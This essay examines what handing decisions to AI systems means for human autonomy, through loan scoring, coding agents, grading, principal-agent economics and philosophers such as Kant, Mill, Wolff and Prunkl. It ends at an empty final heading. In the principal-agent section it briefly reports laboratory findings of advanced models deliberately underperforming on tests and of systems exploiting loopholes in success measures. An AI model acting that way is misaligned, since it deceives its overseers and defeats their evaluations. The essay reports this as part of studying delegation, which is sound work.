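# Handing decisions to AI systems and what it means for human autonomy

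## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Handing a decision to an AI system means letting software decide something that a person, company or public body had the authority to decide. A bank does this when it lets a program accept or refuse loan applications, and so does anyone who lets a filter sort their email before they see it. The practice is decades old, but it has spread from narrow sorting tasks into medicine, law, hiring, programming and personal advice.

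Handing a decision to an AI system bears on personal autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasons. Some writers think AI systems emancipate people by freeing them from drudgery and giving them access to expertise that many could never afford. Others expect people to lose skills and become subject to decisions that nobody can explain or undo. The dispute is hard to follow when "delegation" covers everything from asking a chatbot a question to letting it move money. "Autonomy" is ambiguous too, because engineers call a machine autonomous when it operates without a human directing each step. A robot vacuum cleaner has a good deal of this system autonomy but no personal autonomy.

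### Decisions, tasks and machines

A decision settles a question that leaves room for judgement. For example, two competent loan officers can read the same file on a self-employed borrower with two good years and one terrible one, disagree about whether the borrower is a reasonable risk, and both have defensible grounds. Adding a column of figures, by contrast, is executing a task, because anyone who follows the procedure will get the one correct sum.

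People can hand over a decision by accident because decisions often look like clerical work. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes platforms that have language models label posts as "hate speech" or "incitement", and hiring managers who may use them to rank who counts as "qualified". People disagree about what these words mean, so applying them involves choosing a meaning. A platform that believes it has only outsourced some sorting has therefore also outsourced part of its policy.

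AI systems differ in what they produce. A predictive model computes a score or a category from patterns in past cases, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to text, so it can summarise a loan file or argue for refusing the loan. An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps and acts through software or machines. For example, it might fetch the applicant's bank statements, work out the ratio of debt to income, write the refusal and send it. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* separates assistive systems, which support a decision while a human acts, from agentic systems, which act on the user's behalf. This distinction depends on who acts, but a predictive model that never acts can still settle every loan if the officer always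 follows its score.

### What delegation consists of

Delegating, in the sense that applies to both people and machines, means letting another party settle a question one has the authority to settle, within limits one has set or accepted. Someone without that authority cannot delegate the decision, so a clerk who lets a chatbot approve a payment that only the finance director may approve has overstepped.

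Authority over a decision comes with some discretion, meaning room to choose. *Artificial Intelligence* (Braun, 2019), a working paper on handing human decisions to machines, recalls how political scientists describe elected representatives: a "delegate" carries out instructions with no discretion, a "trustee" has full discretion, and good representation mixes the two. AI systems span a similar range. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes atomic execution, where an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, where it may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals of its own choosing.

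Limits on discretion can cap how much money an agent can spend, or let it read certain rows of a database without changing any. Tomašev and colleagues add a rule that an agent passing work to another agent may hand over only the permissions the sub-task requires, so that one compromised agent at the end of a chain cannot access everything.

A principal, the person or body that hands the decision over, should also be able to take it back. Revocability here means a practical ability, which a legal right alone does not provide. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers may have the right to switch off its scoring software but lack the staff to make the decisions itself. Revoking an agent's authority also does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of the task, and contrast drafting an email with sending one.

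The last part of the definition is answerability, which means that somebody must be able to give reasons for the outcome and bear its consequences. Tomašev and colleagues hold that whoever accepts a task answers for all of it, including any parts they delegate to others. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B answers to A when C fails. This requires records, because an organization can hardly explain what it cannot reconstruct. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every agent action.

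Delegation gets confused with using a tool, taking advice, deferring and abdicating. A buyer choosing between two mortgages uses a tool if she compares total costs in a spreadsheet. She takes advice if she asks a chatbot which mortgage suits her and weighs its reasons against what she knows of her own plans. She defers if she adopts the chatbot's judgement because it is the chatbot's, without weighing the reasons herself. She delegates if she instructs an agent to choose and sign within terms she has set. She abdicates if she hands over the choice while no longer able or willing to judge the result, justify it or answer for it. Deferring and delegating can both be sensible, and a buyer who delegates has not abdicated if she can read the contract, say why she trusted the agent and cancel in time.

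### The parties, and whose decision it is

A lending decision involves at least four parties. The bank is the principal, the AI system makes all or part of the decision, a developer built the system, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The developer is easy to overlook because its work is finished before the first application arrives, but that work includes deciding which past loans the model draws on and which kind of mistake counts as worse.

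Economists have long studied what can go wrong when one party, the principal, delegates to another, the agent. In the standard problem, the agent has its own motives, withholds information and acts in its own interest. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they acknowledge laboratory work in which advanced models deliberately underperformed on tests. Their more ordinary worry is a badly specified objective. A developer rewards the wrong thing, or a system finds a loophole in the measure of success, and the principal gets high scores instead of what it wanted. Software can also delegate to people. In ride-hailing and logistics, it already allocates work and sets performance targets, so a driver both carries out the system's tasks and is subject to its decisions.

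Delegating a decision about oneself differs from delegating one about other people. The mortgage buyer chose to use an agent, set its terms, bears most of the loss if it chooses badly, and can stop using it. A loan applicant did not choose the bank's software or set its terms, cannot stop the bank from using it, and may not even know about it. The bank cannot consent on the applicant's behalf, and its satisfaction with the average result does little to help someone it wrongly refused.

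The person a decision is about therefore needs to be given reasons and a way to contest them, which a buyer who delegates their own choice can do without. Public authorities often have a legal duty to give reasons. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, a study of administrative decisions, examines when an authority can meet that duty with reasons generated by a language model, and stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively. When an authority refuses a request, a fluent explanation helps the citizen only if it gives the actual grounds for the refusal.

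### Six degrees, from information to action without review

Delegation comes in degrees. Here is one loan application at each of them, on the assumption that the software's assessment is unfavourable.

| Degree | What the system does | What the loan officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Displays income, debts and an estimated 8% chance of default | Weighs the figures and decides |
| Recommendation | Adds the advice to refuse, with reasons | Decides with the advice in view |
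| Preset default | Opens the decision form with "refuse" already selected | Confirms the entry or changes it |
| Approval of a prepared action | Writes the refusal letter and holds it | Releases the letter or rejects it |
| Action with a veto | Sends the letter at five o'clock unless someone objects | May stop it before then |
| Action without review | Sends the letter at once | Nothing in this case; perhaps reads monthly totals |

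If the officer goes home early, a letter that needs approval stays where it is, while a letter that is only subject to a veto goes out. Systems on the lower rungs can also have more control than they appear to. For example, if the bank requires officers to refuse anyone above a 7% chance of default, a system that only displays a figure of 8% has made the decision.

A bank can also delegate different decisions to different degrees. It could let the software grant small loans without review and send every proposed refusal to a person. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In fields such as healthcare, they recommend narrow, short-lived permissions, with human approval where appropriate.

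Surveys from 2026 find companies all along this range. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that in July every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited AI agents to looking things up. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that in December 41% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. The figures come from different populations and different questions, and EY, which ran the December survey with Oxford Economics, is a consultancy with an interest in controls.

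The share of organizations that hand decisions to AI systems, or plan to, can also fall. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, looked at organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said they already let certain changes go into live software on automated checks alone, or were engineering their systems to allow it within a year. In August, 56% said so. Because the question covers both existing practice and plans, the 19-point fall in one month is probably due more to companies reconsidering their plans, or to a different set of respondents, than to companies removing systems they had already built.

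### Formal and real authority

In the table's first four rows, the loan officer is the legal decision-maker but may not control what is decided. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this distinction. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board but seldom control it in practice, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

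The model has a boss and a subordinate choosing among projects that look identical until someone investigates. The boss discovers what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and pays for the effort a cost *g(E)* that climbs ever more steeply. The subordinate discovers it with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite and gains *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average; *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

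*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

It is rational for an uninformed boss to rubber-stamp whatever the subordinate proposes, because some of the alternatives are bad and she cannot tell which. For example, if the boss has a 10% chance of being informed (*E* = 0.1) and the subordinate has a 90% chance (*e* = 0.9), the boss chooses the project in 10% of cases, the subordinate chooses it in 81%, and no project goes ahead in the other 9%. Although the boss holds all the formal authority, she chooses only about one in nine of the projects that go ahead.

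Setting the derivative of her payoff to zero gives *g′(E) = B(1 − αe)*, which means she investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit to her. The right-hand side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (*e* rises) or better aligned with her (*α* rises). If the subordinate is a loan-scoring system, each improvement in the system gives the loan officer less reason to check it, so real authority moves to the system even though the organization chart stays the same. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the other factors that have this effect, and a loan officer with two hundred files and a deadline faces both. Evidence on how well human review works in practice comes later.

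The analogy fails on motivation. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving away formal authority is that a subordinate works harder to find good projects when he knows the boss cannot overrule him. Motivation does not affect scoring software, so this argument does not apply when the subordinate is a machine. The remaining benefit is mostly relief from overload, and the boss still loses control.

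### Three definitions and three test cases

Recent writers on AI define delegation differently. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define it narrowly, as using an AI-generated recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation than before. Asking for background information does not count, though acting on the answer may.

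Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also propose ways to tell when consulting an AI becomes delegating to it. One is to see whether users adopt the AI's recommendation when it conflicts with their own earlier view, with expert advice, or with an alternative the experimenter presents. Another is to measure whether people search less, spend less time on the options, ask for fewer second opinions, or become less willing to justify the choice in their own words. Nobody yet knows how common AI delegation is by this standard because, as they acknowledge, most existing studies record intentions, willingness and self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI in decisions that matter.

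In *From delegation to moral abdication*, Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgement the user hands to the model and how much epistemic control the user has, meaning control over the body of knowledge the model draws on to process the prompt. Mühlhoff reads prompts as "delegation artifacts" whose wording shows how user and system have divided the thinking. Mühlhoff uses the classification to argue that it is defensible to use language models only as tools, with people keeping control of the knowledge base, judging independently, and being able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. When these conditions are not met, delegation risks becoming moral abdication.

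Tomašev and colleagues describe "intelligent delegation" as a series of decisions about who does which task, which also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear and gives the parties grounds for trust. They also set a complexity floor. Tasks that are unimportant, predictable and short can be delegated without this process, because negotiating and verifying would take more effort than the task is worth.

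A spam filter falls below that floor. It also falls outside Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's definition most of the time, since the user adopts no recommendation and a single message rarely matters much. Mühlhoff's scheme concerns language models, and a traditional filter has no prompt to examine. On the scheme's two dimensions, the user would give up very little judgement and have almost no control over the data behind the filter. Yet the filter acts without review, and it occasionally sends a job offer to the junk folder. On the broad definition this is delegation of the highest degree, but it is mostly harmless because the stakes are low and wrongly filtered messages stay in the junk folder, so how much someone delegates has to be measured separately from how much it matters.

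Coding agents are the best-documented case. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average. The figures come from an AI model's reading of transcripts and leave out non-interactive use, where people presumably steer less.

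This is delegation as Tomašev and colleagues understand it, and a favourable instance, since automated tests can verify much of the result. Under Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's definition, a programmer who lets the agent make every execution decision has delegated if they accept the code unread, but not if they check it independently by testing and reading it, even though the agent has the same discretion in both cases.

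Anthropic's data also suggest that people who understand more hand over more. In sessions where the user appeared to be an expert, each instruction set off about twelve actions, compared with five for novices. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a similar pattern in an earlier Anthropic study, where new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Competent people can delegate a lot, at least where they can tell a good result from a bad one.

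Grading is harder, because a mark is a judgement about another person. A teacher who pastes in an essay and asks for a mark hands over both the judgement and the standard. A teacher who adds a sample solution and a marking scheme keeps control of the material behind the mark. Mühlhoff's second dimension covers this kind of difference. In *GradeLegal* (2026), a study of German law examinations, GPT-5 used such material, and its agreement with expert graders reached up to 0.911 in public law. The study measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, penalises large disagreements more than small ones and has a maximum of 1. The result matched the agreement among human graders.

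*SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, takes its criterion from the law of examinations, which requires a grading method to apply a stated standard and justify the result. By that criterion, agreement with human graders is not enough to justify a teacher handing over the marking. Each student is owed an explanation of their own mark, and a high average rate of agreement does not provide one. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) traces the difficulty to grading itself. Language models treated grading as sorting answers into fixed classes, while teaching assistants also considered the conventions and aims of the particular course. The model behaviour that conflicted with the assistants' marking was still useful for feedback, given appropriate human control.

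Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno would count the teacher as delegating whenever the mark goes through with little checking. Tomašev and colleagues would want to divide the work until each piece can be verified. Whether an answer cites the right rule can be verified, but the quality of the whole argument may never be, and they accept that graders can disagree even with a precise marking scheme. Mühlhoff, the most demanding, uses automated grading and the termination of contracts in public administration as case studies, and argues that in both, the interface and the institutional framing can hide how much judgement has passed to the system.

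Mühlhoff's standard may be too demanding. Patients have no control over what their surgeon knows and cannot judge the operation independently, yet hardly anyone calls that abdication. The best reply is that the surgeon can be held accountable for the operation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that delegation to doctors and lawyers is partial, open to challenge and subject to accountability, whereas a language model has no professional liability and offers no recourse. If accountability is the main difference, the problem with delegating to a language model is less the user's ignorance than the lack of institutions around the model, which could change.

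### Whether to delegate at all

Braun argued in 2019 that people should ask how to better decide when, why and how to delegate decisions to machines before they ask how to improve the machines, which is the usual response when an automated decision goes wrong. On this account, trustworthy delegation keeps open the option of not delegating, even when a cost-benefit analysis favours the machine, because delegating may still do social or political damage that the analysis leaves out.

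Braun argues that institutions take delegation for granted. They share the assumption that machine decisions are better, whether that means cheaper or more secure, and this keeps them from asking whether to delegate at all. Even the European expert group's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Braun otherwise praises, do not mention the option of not delegating. Braun's argument rests partly on Hannah Arendt's political philosophy. A more practical part draws on research about principals and agents, which shows that overconfident principals do badly. The main concern in that research is whether the agent will represent the principal's interests, and knowing that a system is accurate does not settle that.

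Braun thinks that delegation becomes unavoidable once a technology is ready for the market, and so wants citizens, companies and regulators to test beforehand where it should and should not happen, in supervised experiments known as regulatory sandboxes. Anyone who claims that a machine is safer than a person also needs to say what purpose it is safe enough for. Societies accept road deaths as part of having cars, but Braun notes that lifts became widespread only after people considered them absolutely safe.

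Braun says little about the drawbacks of keeping decisions in human hands. Human loan officers, for example, are slow and have prejudices. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno insist on comparing AI with the alternative each person has, since the same AI advice that supplements a lawyer for one person replaces a lawyer another could never afford. Braun also offers no test for when the social harm of delegating outweighs the benefit, so a bank could not use the proposal to settle what to delegate. But the bank would have to ask whether software should be refusing people at all before asking how to make its refusals more accurate. It might well decide to let software approve loans on its own but require refusals to come from a person the applicant can argue with.

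## Whether delegating a decision gives up autonomy

Braun's option of not delegating matters most if people lose something by handing over a decision even when the machine chooses well. Many people suspect that they do. A nurse might let an AI agent manage her savings because she would rather spend her evenings on other things. She may end up with more money than if she had picked the funds herself, but she has perhaps governed her own life a little less. Philosophers disagree about whether she has, because they disagree about what self-government requires.

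### What the main accounts of autonomy imply

Most accounts of autonomy impose two kinds of condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls authenticity and competency. Authenticity requires that the values and motives behind a choice be the person's own. Competency requires that the person be able to reason, choose and carry out choices, which takes ordinary capacities such as memory, planning and self-control. The nurse is competent, since she could learn about funds if she cared to. It is harder to say what makes the wish to delegate count as her own.

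Harry Frankfurt's answer depends on people's desires about their own desires. The nurse has a first-order desire to hand her savings over. She acts autonomously if she also wholeheartedly wants that desire to be the one she acts on. A man who puts every choice to a chatbot out of an anxiety he wishes he did not have is also doing what he wants, but he does not want to act on that desire. On Frankfurt's account he is not autonomous, even if he uses the same software in the same way as the nurse.

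Gerald Dworkin adds a condition on how the endorsement comes about. According to Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin requires that the person identify with her desires and values after critical reflection, and that nothing has influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to her. Dworkin calls the second requirement procedural independence. If a salesman frightened the nurse about markets until she came to like the idea of delegating, she lacks procedural independence, however sincere she is. Vice thinks that meeting both requirements is still not enough for autonomy.

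The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes well-known problems with accounts of autonomy based on endorsement. If "identifying" with a desire means only admitting that one has it, then an addict who admits to a craving identifies with it. If it means approving of the desire, then nobody is autonomous with respect to their faults. There is also a regress, because if a desire is authentic only once a higher desire endorses it, the higher desire needs endorsement too, and so on. This matters for delegation because a person's approval of her reliance on an assistant may itself be a product of that reliance.

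John Christman argues that a person's autonomy depends on how she came to have her desires, and on whether she would reject them if she knew this history. Two nurses with identical desires today can therefore differ in autonomy if one began delegating after losing patience with fund reports and the other began after her bank spent years making its manual controls tedious.

Joseph Raz adds an external condition, that a person must have an adequate range of options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines a man in a pit who can decide only things like when to eat and sleep. The man may endorse all of these decisions and still not lead an autonomous life. The condition applies to a whole life, so an employer that offers the nurse only one pension, managed by AI, does little damage to her autonomy. Delegating may even widen her options by freeing her evenings.

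Relational accounts start from the fact that people become and remain autonomous among other people. Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes self-determination (having real freedoms and opportunities) from self-governance (roughly, authenticity and competence), and adds self-authorization, which means regarding oneself as entitled to decide about one's life and answer for it. On this view, depending on others is not a defect. Natalie Stoljar and others go further and require substantive independence. They hold that someone who forms her plans under severe constraint by others is not autonomous, even if she entered that position voluntarily. The nurse meets this requirement too. A woman who gladly lets her husband set the goals of the agent that handles all her money may not, although Frankfurt could not object if she is wholehearted about it.

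Stoljar's requirement is not neutral between ways of life. If a freely chosen life under someone else's command cannot be autonomous, a monk and a career soldier have grounds to object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that a modest requirement of this kind is acceptable if reasonable people with different outlooks could accept the values built into it.

Philosophers disagree mostly about which facts determine whether delegating a decision gives up autonomy. Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman consider how the person came to delegate the decision. Raz, Mackenzie and Stoljar also consider the situation she is in, including after she delegates. None of these accounts treats delegation as a loss of autonomy merely because someone else then decides.

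### The argument that delegating forfeits autonomy

There is an older and stricter line of thought on which it is a loss. It runs:

1. Autonomy requires acting on one's own judgement.
2. A delegated decision rests on another's judgement.
3. So whoever delegates a decision gives up autonomy over it.

This argument draws on ideas from Kant, Mill and the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, though none of them states it in this three-line form.

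Kant, in *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), defines enlightenment as release from "self-incurred tutelage". Tutelage is the inability to use one's understanding without direction from another, and it is self-incurred when it comes from a lack of courage rather than intelligence. Kant's examples are relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for decisions about diet. "I need not think, if I can only pay," Kant writes. A critic could say the same of subscribing to an AI assistant.

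*Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, distinguishes two failings in this passage and its surroundings. In the first, a person does not use her own understanding at all and borrows someone else's, like a toddler in a baby walker. In the second, she can use her own understanding but lets someone else direct it, like a child on leading strings who can walk but lets an adult steer. A patient who simply adopts the diet his physician chooses shows the first failing. He acquires a belief about what to eat, but he has not thought about it in Kant's strict sense, because he does not grasp the reasons for it.

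The chapter also calls Kant's attack on paying experts too drastic, since the division of labour makes sense, and finds his example of the pastor much better than that of the physician. That seems right, because people lose far less by letting a dietician plan their meals than by letting someone else be their conscience. Kant himself accepted that people must sometimes act on others' judgement. In the same essay, he says that an officer must obey orders and a citizen must pay taxes, provided both remain free to criticise the orders and taxes in public.

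John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a different reason for judging for oneself. Mill grants that custom deserves some deference as evidence of what experience has taught people. But that experience may have been narrow or badly interpreted, and a custom that suits most people may not suit a particular person. Even if the custom is good and does suit him, a person who follows it merely because it is the custom exercises none of his powers of perception, judgement or moral preference. This last objection is the one that bears on AI, because better advice does not answer it.

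Mill then imagines "automatons in human form" that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He thinks that replacing the men and women of his day with these machines would be a considerable loss, however imperfect those people are, because it matters what sort of people do things as well as what they do. Mill objects to replacing people, but he does not condemn here a farmer who lets a machine grow the corn and uses his judgement on something else. The passage supports a claim about the value of exercising judgement, which is weaker than premise 1.

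The full-strength version of premise 1 comes from Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). Wolff's autonomous person makes the final decisions about what he should do. He may do what someone tells him to do, but never because they told him to. He learns about his obligations the way a mathematician learns from a colleague, by following the proof, rather than the way people learn from an explorer, by believing reports of places they have not seen. On a sinking ship, he may follow the captain's orders to avoid deadly confusion, but he would follow a passenger's orders for the same reason if everyone else were doing so.

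Wolff accepts that a patient who commits himself to whatever his doctor prescribes has forfeited his autonomy over his health. But he thinks this can be perfectly reasonable, and wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to do it. A person can forfeit autonomy over one question, one type of question or a whole life, but he remains responsible for what he does even if he obeys blindly. So even on the strictest view, the fact that delegating a decision gives up autonomy does not mean that nobody should do it.

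Some of Wolff's own examples also count against premise 2. If I cannot attend an assembly and send a proxy with instructions on how to vote, the result binds me as if I had been there. If I vote for fair principles of arbitration and the board then rules against me, I must accept the ruling, and I keep my autonomy because the principles came from my own will. But for Wolff, I give up my autonomy if I elect a representative who votes as he sees fit, even if I am pleased with the vote afterwards. By this standard, the nurse keeps her autonomy if she tells the agent to hold 60% in bonds and rebalance every quarter, but not if she tells it to do whatever is best for her, because the agent then decides for her as the representative does.

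### Choosing to be bound, and Sarah's shopping

Gerald Dworkin rejects the view of autonomy behind premise 1. He holds that an autonomous person can be a leader or a follower, and can even say that he wants to be the kind of person who acts at the command of others. If the person reflected on that wish and nobody implanted it, he governs himself by following commands. In *Moral autonomy* (1988), Dworkin counts Kant and Wolff among the philosophers who see the moral agent as necessarily autonomous, and complains that these philosophers conflate claims that range from trivially true to profoundly false.

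That complaint fits premise 1 well. On one reading it is close to trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* points out that nobody can form an intention without treating her own judgement as authoritative, even if it is only the judgement that she should follow someone else's command. Everyone who delegates acts on her own judgement in this sense, so delegating forfeits nothing. (Nor does becoming a slave, which shows how little the reading asks for.)

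On the other reading, a person must judge the merits of each question herself. Delegating then does forfeit autonomy, but so does taking a train without inspecting the brakes. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that people who act on a whim often express their deepest cares better than they would after critical reflection. If so, judging every question on its merits is a poor description of self-government. The argument that delegating forfeits autonomy seems plausible because of the trivial reading, but its conclusion follows only from the demanding one.

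Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, argues that delegating a decision does not give up autonomy as long as it is voluntary and based on informed consent. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping. She tells him, "Choose what you want," and he buys what he likes or, ideally, what he thinks she would like. Nobody forces Sarah to ask him or to eat what he buys. Prunkl concludes that the same reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI.

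Sarah's instruction is about as open-ended as possible, so she is not sending a proxy in Wolff's sense. Wolff would have to say that she has forfeited her autonomy over dinner. Most people would reply that she has lost no meaningful autonomy, and that is a reason to reject the demanding reading of premise 1.

Delegating to an AI system differs from delegating to John more than Prunkl suggests. Sarah knows John, knows roughly what he will bring back, and can look in the bag. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that AI systems mostly lack the signs by which people notice that a tool is failing. People can see a crack in a shovel, and a radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan, but a wrong output from an AI system usually looks like a right one. Users therefore struggle to judge when to rely on the system. Their consent to delegating may be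 voluntary but not very well informed.

Prunkl's broader claim is that human autonomy does not inherently shrink as systems become more autonomous, though some writers fear it must. In Prunkl's view, the harm depends on how people design and use a system and on the context, not on whether it runs without supervision. A recommendation algorithm can manipulate users into spending more time on a platform than they would approve of on reflection, while another system can help a doctor overcome a bias. Automated loan decisions can seriously narrow an applicant's options, but a paper form with a fixed income threshold, which has no system autonomy, can shut out the same applicant.

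Prunkl's claim that delegating a decision does not inherently reduce autonomy is compatible with a strong correlation between the two. Prunkl also acknowledges that risks to people's ability to make and carry out their choices may become more pressing as AI spreads. For example, an agent that sends a thousand letters overnight gives its owner fewer chances to step in than one that drafts them. Someone could therefore accept Prunkl's argument and still want agents to ask permission more often.

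### Who decides who decides

If people can still exercise their own judgement by choosing which decisions to delegate, that choice is worth protecting. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compares six prominent sets of ethical principles for AI, four of which name autonomy explicitly, and draws from them a model it calls "meta-autonomy" or "decide-to-delegate". Under this model, people should keep the power to decide which decisions to take. They may cede a decision for overriding reasons, such as efficacy, but should in principle be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Their choice must also draw on knowledge of how the AI would act in their place. Being able to take a decision back "in principle" is too weak a safeguard, though, because people may lose the skill to make the decision themselves, just as a pilot may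 forget how to land.

In a footnote, Prunkl raises the more awkward question of which "humans" decide to delegate. They could be all humans, users, operators or citizens, and the model's requirements are very different in each case. In the earlier example of the bank's loan software, if the deciding humans are the operators, the bank needs an off switch, which it presumably has. If they are the users, each loan officer must be free to ignore the software. If they are citizens, the decision to delegate belongs to a legislature. If they include everyone whose application the software assesses, each applicant must be able to insist on a human decision, and the bank must keep enough loan officers to provide one.

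Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the power to delegate is unequally distributed, noting that a small fraction of humanity is developing technologies that transform the lives of almost everyone else. They treat this as a matter of justice, but it is also a matter of autonomy, because the model protects only whoever controls the delegation. The forfeiture argument has the same gap because it concerns only what the principal gives up, and the applicant never had the decision to give up.

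### A promise that binds one's later self

A gambler gives an AI agent control of his bank account and tells it to refuse any payment to a betting site for six months, whatever he says later. In the third month he orders it to make a payment, and it refuses. If autonomy requires acting on one's judgement at the time, he gave up his autonomy when he handed over control.

That is hard to believe. On Frankfurt's account, the agent's refusal may serve the gambler's autonomy, if the desire not to gamble is the one he wholeheartedly wants to act on. The case is a counterexample to premise 1, because a person's own judgement need not be his latest one. It also casts doubt on premise 2, since the agent is applying a rule that the gambler wrote. The decide-to-delegate model has a problem too, because the arrangement is useless to the gambler if he can override the agent whenever he likes. An override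 that takes effect after three days might meet both needs, though it would work badly in an emergency.

The man's promise could instead last for life and cover everything he spends. Wolff holds that if I have a duty to obey only because I promised to, I no longer make the laws I live under and have become another person's willing subject. Kant allows a man to postpone his own enlightenment, but only for a short time, and treats as void any contract that would fix a creed for later generations. Mill likewise denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery. Yet Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that even an appeal to the absolute value of free choice leaves room for some kinds of paternalism, so respect for freedom does not always rule out binding oneself.

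The two promises differ in how much the promisor knows about what he is binding himself to. The six-month rule requires one thing, which the gambler understood. A promise to obey for life commits him to orders that nobody has yet thought of, and the forfeiture argument still applies to it.

### No time to decide

Prunkl changes Sarah's story so that she has no time to shop and must ask John. This challenges the reply to the forfeiture argument, because it is no longer obvious that she delegates voluntarily. Prunkl answers that dependence alone cannot destroy autonomy. Everyone depends on electricity and on other people, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. Prunkl instead judges a dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible.

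This is sensible but incomplete, since Prunkl does not say how to tell which dependences are defensible. If Sarah refused to delegate, she would be just as short of time and would also go hungry. Any autonomy she lacks was already missing before she rang John, and asking him restores some of it. Premises 1 and 2 may both be true of her shopping, but the conclusion is wrong about the cause of the loss. Raz's condition identifies the cause better, because Sarah is short of options.

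When a person delegates decisions because she is too busy to make them herself, it matters who made her busy. If she has a new baby, nobody has wronged her. If her employer sets a quota that she can meet only by approving whatever an AI system proposes, the employer has in effect made the decision to delegate, and will probably describe it as hers. The loan officer with two hundred files is in this position. It is better to ask first who set the number of files, and then whether the officer consented to use the software.

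### Career, partner and opinions

A thirty-year-old man lets an AI system choose his career, his partner, and his opinions on immigration and God. He has plenty of options, nobody manipulates him, and he tells everyone he is glad to be rid of the effort. On Frankfurt's account, he is autonomous. He is also autonomous on Dworkin's account if he still welcomes the arrangement after reflecting on it and came to welcome it without undue influence.

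Mill would object strongly to handing over one's decisions. He writes that a man who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except an ape's gift for imitation, while one who chooses for himself uses all of his faculties. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) count the exercise of self-determination as part of autonomy, alongside the capacity for it and other people's respect for it. Someone who has the capacity but never uses it therefore lacks part of autonomy. They also hold that autonomy matters more in weighty matters than in trivial ones, so letting a system choose sixty dinners is less serious than letting it choose whom to marry.

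His three delegations are not equally bad. People have long used career advisers and matchmakers. If the system picks his job, he still has to do it, and he will find out whether he hates it. If it picks his partner, he still has to do the loving himself. In both cases he in effect decides every day whether to stand by the choice.

Delegating his opinions is different from delegating the choice of a job or partner. If he believes something only because the system output it, he has no grounds of his own for keeping or dropping the belief, and by Kant's standard he has not thought about the matter. To judge the job and the partner, he also needs opinions about what is worthwhile. The reply to the forfeiture argument was that a delegator still uses his own judgement to choose what to hand over and whether to take it back. This man has handed over that judgement too. Both premises therefore hold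 for him, even if premise 1 requires only that he exercise judgement somewhere, and the conclusion follows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of responsible adults who can speak for themselves, from ideal autonomy, which few people or none achieve. He probably keeps the basic kind. He can sign a lease, he answers for what he does, and his sister has no right to take over his life for his own good. Mill would object that he has stopped trying for anything more. Stoljar's requirement might lead to a harsher judgment, depending on whether a system that nobody forced on him can constrain him the way an overbearing husband can.

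### Many small delegations

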